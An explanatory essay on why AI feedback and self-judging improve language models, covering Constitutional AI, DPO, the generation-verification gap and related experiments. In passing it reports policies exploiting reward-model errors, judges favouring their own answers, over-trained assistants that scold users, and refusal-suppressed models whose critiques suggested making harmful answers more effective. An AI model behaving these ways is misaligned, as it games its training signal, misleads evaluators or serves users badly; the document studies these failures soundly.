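# Why AI feedback can improve the model that gives it: constitution prompts, the generation-judgment gap and the latent-value account

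## What is RLAIF, and why is it puzzling that it works?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on preferences expressed by a language model rather than a person. The model in training writes two answers to the same prompt. A judge, which may be another language model or a copy of the same one, picks the better answer, and training then makes similar answers more likely. The judge's prompt usually contains written principles for choosing between answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in *Constitutional AI* (2022) and called their list of principles a constitution.

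The method has since become routine, partly because it is cheap. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert puts the 2026 price of a preference label at a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI. But the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Training on preferences

RLAIF uses nearly the same training procedure as an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. Given a prompt x, the resulting model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This probability distribution, π(y | x), is called the policy. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are good answers for it to imitate.

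Training on demonstrations has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to copy. In their running example, someone asks several models who the South African president is. One answers Jacob Zuma, while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that the information may be out of date. The rater prefers the second answer. The prompt, the preferred response (y_w) and the rejected response (y_l) make up a preference pair.

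From many such pairs, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses. Without a brake, the policy would drift towards strange text that happens to exploit the reward model's errors, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

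$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drifting from the starting model. The best policy under this objective is π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. At the optimum, preference training therefore only reweights what the starting model could already produce, and a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

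Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run this relation backwards. The optimal policy fixes the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. So one can drop the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fit the policy straight to the pairs by minimising

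$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Minimising this loss, known as DPO, pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down relative to the starting model, hardest on the pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Nothing in the formula depends on who chose y_w. Put a language model in the rater's place and the result is RLAIF.

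### Representations and directions

A reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. This works because the earlier layers already represent the prompt x and response y as a vector of activations, h(x, y). This vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Liu et al.). In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of these entries. The weights form a vector of the same size, which can be pictured as a direction in the space of representations, and the reward measures how far along that direction a response lies.

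Two dimensions are enough to see the idea. Imagine a map on which every possible response is a dot. Dots further east are less harmful, and dots further north are more like ordinary text in whatever other ways make text probable. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, uses an example of this kind in which the safety direction points due east and the direction favoured by the policy's probabilities points almost due north, with a lean to the east of one tenth. Now take two responses equally far north and four units apart from west to east. Along the policy's arrow their scores differ by only 0.4, so if log-probabilities follow that arrow, the policy produces the harmless response about one and a half times as often as the harmful one. That is close to indifference. Yet the map separates the two cleanly for any procedure that reads the east–west coordinate. (Real representations have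 thousands of dimensions, and whether harmlessness lies along anything as tidy as an arrow is an empirical matter.)

### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues started from an assistant trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with harmful requests. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a made-up app. The researchers told it to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote a critique about invasion of privacy. They then told it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against doing this. Finally, they paired the rewritten answer with the original question, leaving out the first draft and the critique.

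They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, each time drawing at random from 16 pairs of instructions, and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overblown, but the revisions were still less harmful. For the largest models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference, so the improvement probably didn't come from the quality of the written critiques.

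In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model first wrote two answers to each prompt. The judge then received a short text with the conversation, one principle sampled from a second list of 16, the two answers labelled A and B, and an unfinished sentence to complete with A or B. Under one principle, the judge had to pick the less harmful answer, described as the one more likely to come from somebody wise, ethical, polite and friendly. The researchers recorded the probabilities the judge gave to A and B, so a 60–40 judgment entered the training data as 60–40. These graded labels worked much better than recording only the chosen answer. In a variant, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, which drove its probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and the researchers had to clamp them to between 40 and 60%. (According to Lambert, judges today commonly write out their reasoning before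 they choose.) A preference model trained on the judgments then supplied the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm.

Nobody labelled answers as harmful for this training, but people wrote the principles and the worked examples that showed the model how to critique, revise and judge. Crowdworkers also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model generated the rest. The researchers kept human labels for helpfulness, and trained the preference model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

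In Constitutional AI, the judge was a separate pretrained model or, in the step-by-step variant, the original helpful assistant. Constitutional AI was therefore not strict self-improvement, in which the judge and the starting policy are the same checkpoint (the same saved set of parameters). The success of AI feedback is most puzzling in that strict case.

### The puzzle

Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023), an early essay on the method, raised the question "Is this perpetual motion?" and compared the method to teaching a machine ethics by having it write an ethics textbook and then read the book. Young asks why the model gave a harmful answer if it could tell that the answer was harmful, and what its judgment is worth if it could not.

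Suppose first that the model knows only a little about harm. A judge that is right 60% of the time is still useful, because independent errors tend to cancel over many thousands of pairs while the small lean towards the right answer accumulates. Systematic errors do not cancel, and they are a real worry here because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, AI preference data has low noise and high bias. But a judge that is right more often than not must have some information about harm. We still have to explain why that information had so little effect when the model wrote its answer, which is the other half of the dilemma.

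Part of the explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, and plenty of likely text is harmful or wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model ought to represent the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its replies. A model can therefore have information about which answers are bad and still produce them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the method connects a model's intellectual knowledge of ethics to its motivation. In Young's latent-value account, this knowledge is encoded as directions in the model's representation space, and a constitution prompt leads the model to use them when it judges answers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) attributes to models a "hidden knowledge" of quality that is computationally hard to turn into good responses. The explanation from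 pretraining is weaker, though, when the starting policy is an assistant that developers have already trained to answer well.

### What the data-processing inequality rules out, and what it leaves open

The comparison to perpetual motion is based on a theorem called the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends only on Y and unrelated randomness, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Processing Y therefore cannot add information about X, just as copying a photocopy cannot recover a word missing from it.

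Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to self-training. Let X be the truth about the task, in this case which responses are good, and let Z_t be the model's parameters after round t. The model generates data from its parameters, the data determine the next parameters, and so

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

Adding a judge does not loosen the bound if the judge is the same model, since its verdicts also come from Z_t. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show a related result for training without a judge. When a model trains only to reproduce its own output distribution, the best possible successor is an exact copy. Any improvement must come from something besides imitation, which in RLAIF is the judge's selection.

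However, the inequality limits only what an ideal reader could extract from the model's parameters. The model's answers can still improve. If a model answers every yes–no question wrongly, its parameters hold as much information about the right answers as a perfect model's, because anyone who knew it was always wrong could recover them by reversing each reply. Training could therefore make a model's answers far better while the mutual information stayed level or even fell.

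Zenil and colleagues make a similar point with an example in which a single marker sits at an unknown position in a row. With eight positions, the whole row determines the marker's location, which is worth three bits. A learner that can inspect only four positions gets two bits on average, while one that can inspect all eight gets three bits from the same row. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which in principle contain the enemy's plans but are useless to a reader until somebody decrypts them. The paper describes computation as creating usable information and so "invalidating" the inequality, but this is true only for the paper's own measure, which counts only what a limited predictor can use, and it does not contradict Shannon's theorem.

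The game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength through computation, given only the rules and no human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use it to argue that classical information theory misses what a learner with limited computing power can gain. AlphaZero is a weaker precedent for RLAIF than it looks because, as Zenil and colleagues observe of self-play in general, the rules and the winning condition stay fixed outside the model. Harmlessness has no such external standard, so RLAIF has to rely on the model's own judgment.

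The other opening is that the loop in RLAIF is not really closed. Li and colleagues show that with an outside signal S the bound becomes

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

where the last term is whatever S reveals about the target beyond what the parameters already hold. They count constitutions among such signals and cite Bai and colleagues' fixed principles as an example. The amount involved is small, as Bai and colleagues themselves remark of their principles, but a few bits can have enormous leverage. Change "less harmful" to "more harmful" in the judge's prompt and, if the judge is competent, nearly every label reverses. That choice is worth one bit. It settles which way to push, while the ability to tell the two answers apart has to be in the judge already. The choice of prompts brings in information too, because it concentrates training on the requests where the developers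 expect trouble. Young's statement that no new information enters the system is therefore a fair description of the judgments and too strong for the whole pipeline.

Li and colleagues also list frozen judges as outside signals, but in strict self-improvement a frozen judge has the same parameters that the policy starts with. In the first round, it therefore adds nothing to the bound apart from the constitution, the prompts and any worked examples. In later rounds, it can restore information that the policy has lost in training, but never more than the starting checkpoint and the human-written text together contained.

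## Does a model improve when its judge is no stronger than itself?

Many reported successes of AI feedback have little bearing on the puzzle because a larger model did the judging, and the smaller model may simply have absorbed what the larger one knows. Improvement is harder to explain this way when the judge is the same size as the policy, and harder still in strict self-improvement. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested all three setups with Google's PaLM 2 models in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

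### Three judges for one small policy

The policy was always PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the experiments. It learned to summarise Reddit posts, to give helpful replies in conversation and to give harmless ones. For summaries, the researchers first fine-tuned it on Reddit posts with summaries. For dialogue, they started from an instruction-tuned version. The judge in the main runs was the much larger PaLM 2 L. It saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts because language models often favour an answer for its position. They then trained a reward model and the policy as in RLHF, and trained another policy the same way with human labels.

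In the final grading, human raters preferred the AI-trained policy to the untrained baseline for 71% of summaries and 63% of helpful replies, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human labels. Neither trained policy had a significant lead when raters compared the two directly. For harmlessness, raters judged each reply on its own and marked 88% of the AI-trained policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

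| Task | Judge | Preferred to baseline | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | People | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | Larger model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | Same-size model | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries, direct scoring | Same-size model | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue | People | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | Larger model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, direct scoring | Same checkpoint | 66% | not given |

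Length explains part of the gain. The AI-trained policy's summaries averaged 164 characters and the baseline's 132, and raters tend to like longer summaries. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then read off the prediction for equal lengths. That takes more than half of the lead away for summaries but very little for helpful dialogue. (On another dataset, drawn from Stanford's collection of human preferences, neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the correction.)

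The same-size judge, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS, was a poor one. It agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of pairs, and in 56% of cases it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the two summaries. Yet the policy trained with this judge beat the baseline 68% of the time, and its win rate after the length correction was 59%, the same as for the policy trained with the large judge. One reason may be that random errors cancelled out in training. The reward model fitted to this judge's verdicts matched human preferences 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did, though the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

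For the strict test, the researchers dropped the reward model. A frozen copy of the starting policy rated each new reply from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability P that the judge gave to each:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

The judge's prompt was in effect a very short constitution. It told the model to act as an expert rater of helpful and honest replies and described what scores of 1 and 10 meant. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the model it started from 66% of the time.

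This is the clearest evidence that a model can improve under a judge no stronger than itself, but it comes from a single run that tested helpfulness, not harmlessness. The judge had also been instruction-tuned, so it had already trained on examples of how to respond to requests. Lee and colleagues give no length-corrected figure for this run. They chose the final version of each policy from four candidates, with help from an off-the-shelf language model and their own reading of a dozen examples, which let in a little outside judgment. The change of method is a more likely explanation than self-judging for why the result here was 66%, compared with 63% for the large judge. On summaries, direct scoring raised the same small judge's result from 68% to 74%.

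### Harmlessness with a judge of similar strength

The puzzle usually comes up with harmlessness, where the original Constitutional AI experiment is still the most informative. Bai and colleagues ran their main tests on a 52-billion-parameter assistant, the largest size they used, so its judge was no larger. Crowdworkers talked to two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn. The researchers used more than 18,000 of these choices to calculate Elo scores, as in chess, with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

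Fine-tuning on the model's own revisions produced an assistant less harmful than the helpful-only one it came from, but more harmful than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning on AI judgments then made it less harmful than either. At the same level of helpfulness, the AI-trained assistants were less harmful than those trained on human feedback. Letting the judge reason before choosing made the assistant slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

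The comparison is somewhat biased against human labels, however. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who tested the assistants to prefer, between two equally harmless replies, the one that explained its objection over the one that dodged the question. The people who had earlier labelled the training data had no such instruction, and their labels tended to reward dodging. The assistant trained on those labels was therefore tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on.

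There is stronger evidence of improvement over the starting point. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to replies to 64 held-out prompts. By this measure, the AI-trained assistants became steadily less harmful during training, while the helpful-only assistant became more harmful. Over-trained assistants, however, scolded users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

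### The objection that the judge was simply stronger

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that AI feedback often gets credit for gains that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can match. A common recipe for open models was to fine-tune them on GPT-3.5's answers and then train them on GPT-4's preferences. The researchers applied this recipe to several base models and measured how often the resulting models beat an older OpenAI model. For most of them, the preference stage raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But the models did as well or better when fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers alone, and adding preference training after that helped little or not at all. The pattern was much the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

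This is striking because the test favoured preference training. The same model gave the feedback and graded the outcome, using the same prompt.

Imitating a stronger model can improve a student more than training it on preferences between its own answers. In a toy example, 100 possible answers are ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher's answers cluster around 80th place, and a weak student's cluster around 40th. Perfectly accurate preferences between the student's own answers will move it up, but it produces almost no answers near 80th place for training to reinforce. Training it to copy the teacher's answers moves it there directly.

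The objection applies to Lee and colleagues' main runs, in which PaLM 2 L judged a much smaller policy. Copying PaLM 2 L's own summaries might have worked just as well. The objection may also apply to the same-size run. That policy had learned to summarise from Reddit's summaries, which raters liked much less than the output of the trained policies, and the instruction-tuned judge may have been able to write better summaries than Reddit's.

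The objection does not apply to the strict run, where the critic and the starting policy are the same model, so copying the critic's answers would bring no improvement. It also does not explain Bai and colleagues' results on harm. Neither the pretrained judge nor the helpful-only assistant, when answering on its own, was as harmless as the trained assistant, so there was no more harmless model to copy.

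The way Sharma and colleagues built their pairs suggests that their null result, in which feedback added nothing once the critic had also written the demonstrations, does not count against self-judging. Each pair set an answer from the teacher against one from the student. With GPT-4 as both teacher and critic, it would usually pick its own answer, so the feedback largely repeated what fine-tuning had already taught the student. In self-judging, both answers come from the policy, so this overlap does not arise. Sharma and colleagues make only a limited claim about instruction following, and they mention safety training as a place where AI feedback may still be useful.

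They also trained Mistral 7B on preferences between Llama 7B's answers, and Llama on preferences between Mistral's. Mistral's win rate was 68.5% with Llama's answers and 71.1% with its own, while Llama's was only 47.6% with Mistral's answers and 45.0% with its own. The win rate depended far more on which model was trained than on which model wrote the answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations may limit how much it can gain from preferences. This is close to what the latent-value account would predict, though two models are little evidence for it.

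### Models that reward themselves

Lee and colleagues' strict run kept the judge frozen. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the judge change along with the policy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written conversations and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times, out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. The resulting model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

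After one round of self-judging, GPT-4 preferred the new model to the old one in 55.5% of comparisons and the old one in 11.7%; the rest were ties. After a second round, it preferred the newest model to its predecessor in 47.7% and the predecessor in 12.5%. In a small blind test on 50 instructions, the researchers' own ratings also favored the newer models. Over the two rounds, the share of pairs on which the model agreed with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, so it became a slightly better judge even though the new training data contained no examples of judging.

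Most of the judge's skill came from people, however. The model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs before it was trained on grading examples and 78.7% afterward. The examples worked because the researchers had a model write the gradings and kept only those that matched human rankings. Learning to grade better did not change the quality of the model's own answers, which improved only when training used its judgments.

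The loop had other outside help from a separate chat model, which wrote the new prompts, and from Claude 2, which compared successive checkpoints to decide when each round of training should stop. Answers also became 2.3 times as long, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the ratings. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and scores on several standard knowledge and reasoning tests slipped. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address the same weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of whole answers. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety tests, so their work does not fill the gap that Lee and colleagues left on harmlessness.

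"Self-rewarding" now refers to different methods. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for example, the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. This method doesn't prompt the model to judge the answer, so results about that reward cannot explain what a constitution adds.

### Self-judging in current training

DeepSeek used the method on a frontier model. Programs can often check answers in coding and mathematics. For more open-ended requests, the company followed the constitutional approach and used DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It credits this with a significant improvement on subjective evaluations but publishes no figures and no comparison with a version trained without the votes. The report is good evidence that a leading developer found self-judging worth using, but weak evidence of how much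 the votes contributed.

By 2026, training methods often combine self-judgment with other signals. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about sound writes several chains of reasoning for one question. A copy of the model compares them in pairs, and each chain's score is the share of the others it beats, with ties counting as half. Training adds a fraction of this score to a reward for the outcome. This outside reward keeps training from relying on self-judgment alone, which is sensible engineering, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of any gain comes from the self-judgments.

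The coding company Cursor found another use for a model's verdicts on itself. As Lambert describes it, a model reviewed its own attempts at coding tasks during the training of Composer 2.5, guided by a prompt that listed common bugs. Where it found one, it inserted a hint into the text. Training then pulled the model's ordinary predictions towards the ones it made with the hint in view. The judge here needed no greater ability than the policy, only a better prompt. That is the same asymmetry as in RLAIF, without a preference label. (Cursor combined this with other training signals, including whether the code was correct.)

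Today's judges have also had much more training in evaluating text than PaLM 2 XS had. Lambert notes that developers train leading models extensively for this task because the labs and their customers use them for it. This makes self-judging more practical and less puzzling, since some of the judge's ability to assess quality comes from that training, not just pretraining.

Such judges have a known bias toward their own answers. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 graded answers from three models on how well they met the user's goal. With one style of prompt, it gave its own answers an average of 4.93 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for Qwen's and 3.95 for Kimi's. This gap only suggests bias, since DeepSeek's answers may also have been better. A flat bonus for its own work would do no harm in strict self-improvement, because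 both answers in each pair come from the same model and the bonus cancels. But a preference for the model's most typical phrasing would not cancel, and training could strengthen it.

### Small open models

Attempts to repeat Constitutional AI on small models have had mixed results. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied both stages to Llama 3-8B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, while the average score on a test of general conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. The final model also tended to get stuck at the end of a reply, repeatedly wishing the user a great day.

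Zhang's experiment included no larger model, so it cannot show that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, as Zhang suggests it may. Zhang traced the repetition to revisions full of repeated emojis, which the small model wrote in the first stage and then learned to imitate. Better filtering might have prevented this. The improvement in safety is not clear evidence for self-judging either, because Llama critiqued and revised its own answers but GPT-4o chose between answers in the preference stage. Sharma and colleagues' objection applies to that stage.

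Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique without training. They suppressed the tendency to refuse in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then asked each model to answer 90 harmful requests, critique its answers and rewrite them. Rewrites from the two Llama-based models were much less harmful than the original answers, especially for the model trained to reason at length. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved little. They often failed to identify harmful answers, and some critiques included ways to make a harmful answer more effective.

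Yet the two weaker critics had not lost the relevant knowledge. All four models still scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. The contrast was most extreme in Qwen2.5, which could still pick out harmful situations from a list of options but nearly always answered no when Chacón Menke and Phan asked whether a described action was wrong. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing. The suppression may have damaged these models in ways that ordinary training would not, but Qwen2.5's ability to judge evidently depended on the form of the question as well as on its knowledge.

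## When can a model judge better than it generates?

A model can learn from its own judgments only if it rates its better answers above its worse ones. Researchers call this advantage of judging over producing answers the generation-verification gap. They measure it in several ways, not all of which are relevant to RLAIF. These measures can give different results, even on whether a given model has a gap.

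### Early measurements

OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared three scores. G was the average quality of a single answer. D was the quality of the answer picked from N attempts by a discriminator trained to predict whether an answer has flaws. C was the quality of the answer picked based on how severe a flaw the model's written critique described. If D is higher than G, the model can detect flaws that it fails to avoid. If D is also higher than C, it detects flaws that it cannot put into words. On some simple tasks, such as addition and alphabetical ordering, C was higher than D, but people had checked the critiques for validity, so C included human judgment. Scale improved critique writing more than summary writing, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

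In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The estimates were encouraging, and they improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it. Only the first skill helps a judge choose between two replies to the same prompt, because it involves recognising a bad answer rather than a hard question.

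### The gap as a number

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the idea an exact form. A model f writes responses y to a prompt x, and a model g gives each one a score û. A weight function w turns scores into weights, which change how often each response appears:

$$f_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\cdot w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

If J is the average true quality of a model's responses, the gap is

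$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J(f_w)-J(f)$$

In strict self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The simplest weighting filters responses, giving 1 to those that pass a threshold and 0 to the rest. If the weight is exp(û/β) instead, the reweighted distribution is exactly the best policy under the KL-penalised objective of RLHF and RLAIF. The gap is therefore the improvement that one round of self-judged training would bring if it reached its optimum.

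Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a prompt are good, and its judge passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 responses, 48 good ones and 16 bad ones pass, so 75% of the responses that pass are good. The gap between 75% and the original 60% is 15 percentage points.

A model that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. It divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement, then averages over prompts. In the example, filtering gained 15 of the 40 available points, so the relative gap is 0.375.

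For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the gap into

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where u is true quality, and the covariance and the mean run over the model's own responses. The gap is positive whenever better responses tend to get higher weights. A judge can be wrong often and still be useful, as PaLM 2 XS was when it agreed with human raters on only 62.7% of pairs. But if all the responses to a prompt are equally good, even a perfect judge gains nothing.

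### Why a more accurate judge can be less useful

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to 500 school mathematics problems. Its answers were right 94% of the time, but only 75.2% of its verdicts were right, mostly because it rejected many correct answers. Filtering by those verdicts would still have helped, since the figures imply that 96.8% of the answers it accepted were correct, almost three points more than among all its answers.

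Once the judge could see the reasoning behind each answer, it passed 99% of the answers. Its accuracy rose sharply to 94.6%, simply because nearly all the answers were right. It was much less useful as a filter, and the gain from filtering fell below one point.

This matters because another way to measure the gap is to subtract accuracy at answering from accuracy at judging. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, write down a measure of this kind for a model that judges a single answer of its own. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics it would be −19 points, although filtering helps. On a set of factual questions where Qwen3-8B was right only 23.2% of the time, a judge that rejected everything would score +54 points without telling any two answers apart. (For answers that users propose, Davidson and colleagues do correct for such trivial strategies.)

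The filtering gains calculated from Tu and colleagues' figures also have a weakness, because the model gave only one answer per question. A judge that could only recognise hard questions would still raise the share of correct answers among those it kept, by rejecting most answers to the hard questions. That skill would not help in RLAIF, which compares answers to the same prompt. Song and colleagues' definition avoids the problem by reweighting answers within each prompt.

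### How large the gap is in mathematics and puzzles

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In another, the model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10. The researchers also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs, the format closest to RLAIF.

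These are the results for the Qwen-1.5 family on the same kind of school mathematics problems:

| Model size | Answers correct | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score | Relative gap, probability of "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 points | −0.1% | −1.6% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 points | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 points | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 points | 5.5% | 15.8% |
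| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 points | 8.0% | −15.5% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 points | 8.4% | −6.7% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 points | 15.0% | 18.7% |

When models write out their scores, the relative gap grows roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Song and colleagues call this growth monotonic, though the 7B model falls below the 4B one. The absolute gap shows no such trend. When the score was instead the probability the model gave to "Correct", the 14B and 32B models would have made themselves worse, although both had a positive gap with written judgments. A model's gap therefore depends partly on how it is asked to judge.

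Combining checks also helped. When Qwen-2 7B kept only the answers that passed three different checks, its gap was 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single check. Different prompts evidently draw out partly different information about the same answer, which gives some support to the idea that a constitution could draw out more.

Two opposing effects underlie the gap's growth with scale. When Song and colleagues varied one model at a time, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. In strict self-improvement, the judge and generator are the same model, so both change together and larger models won't necessarily gain more. Among models further trained as assistants, the trend disappeared in two Qwen families and held in Llama-2, where the evidence comes from only three models. This limits how well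 the finding applies to RLAIF, because most RLAIF judges have had such training.

The evidence that very small models have no gap is also mixed. Song and colleagues give Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as examples, but their detailed results show small positive gaps for both under most methods. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does report a size threshold. Gemma 3 1B failed to improve by revising its own work, and small models often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones. A 4B model got better at logic puzzles about two or three people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, but it could not train itself to handle puzzles about six to eight people. The paper also cites successes with models as small as 1.5B and suggests that the outcome may depend heavily on the subject and the model family.

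Sudoku shows that a task can be easy to check in principle and still produce no gap. Solving large Sudoku grids is computationally hard, while checking a finished grid is simple. Yet on four-by-four puzzles, most of the models could not improve their results by checking and filtering their own solutions. Qwen-2 72B was an exception, and filtering raised its share of correct solutions from 8.8% to about 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining and very little checked Sudoku. If so, the gap depends on whether the model has learned to check that kind of problem, however easy checking is in theory.

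A generation-judgment gap can arise even when no judge reads the answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7B mathematics model whenever its final answer matched the most common one among its 32 attempts. Accuracy on new problems roughly doubled at its peak, then collapsed with longer training. Majority voting requires final answers that can be counted, so it can't be used to judge a reply to someone in distress.

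### Recognising facts before recalling them

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual questions. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering never raised any model's score by as much as one point, and it often lowered the score slightly. They argue that a fact either appeared in a model's training data or did not, and that looking at an answer doesn't help.

Davidson and colleagues disagree. They invented 150 facts, for example that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained two sizes of model from each of four families on these sentences alone. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to supply the missing fact, confirm a correct answer and reject a wrong one.

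Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could produce them. With more training the gap usually closed, though it never did in the smallest Phi-4 model. The gap reopened when the researchers continued training on unrelated facts. The ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off much higher.

The last experiment replaced each fact with a new version. The models soon gave the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. None of the new sentences had stated that the old answer was now wrong.

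Commercial models show a similar pattern. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

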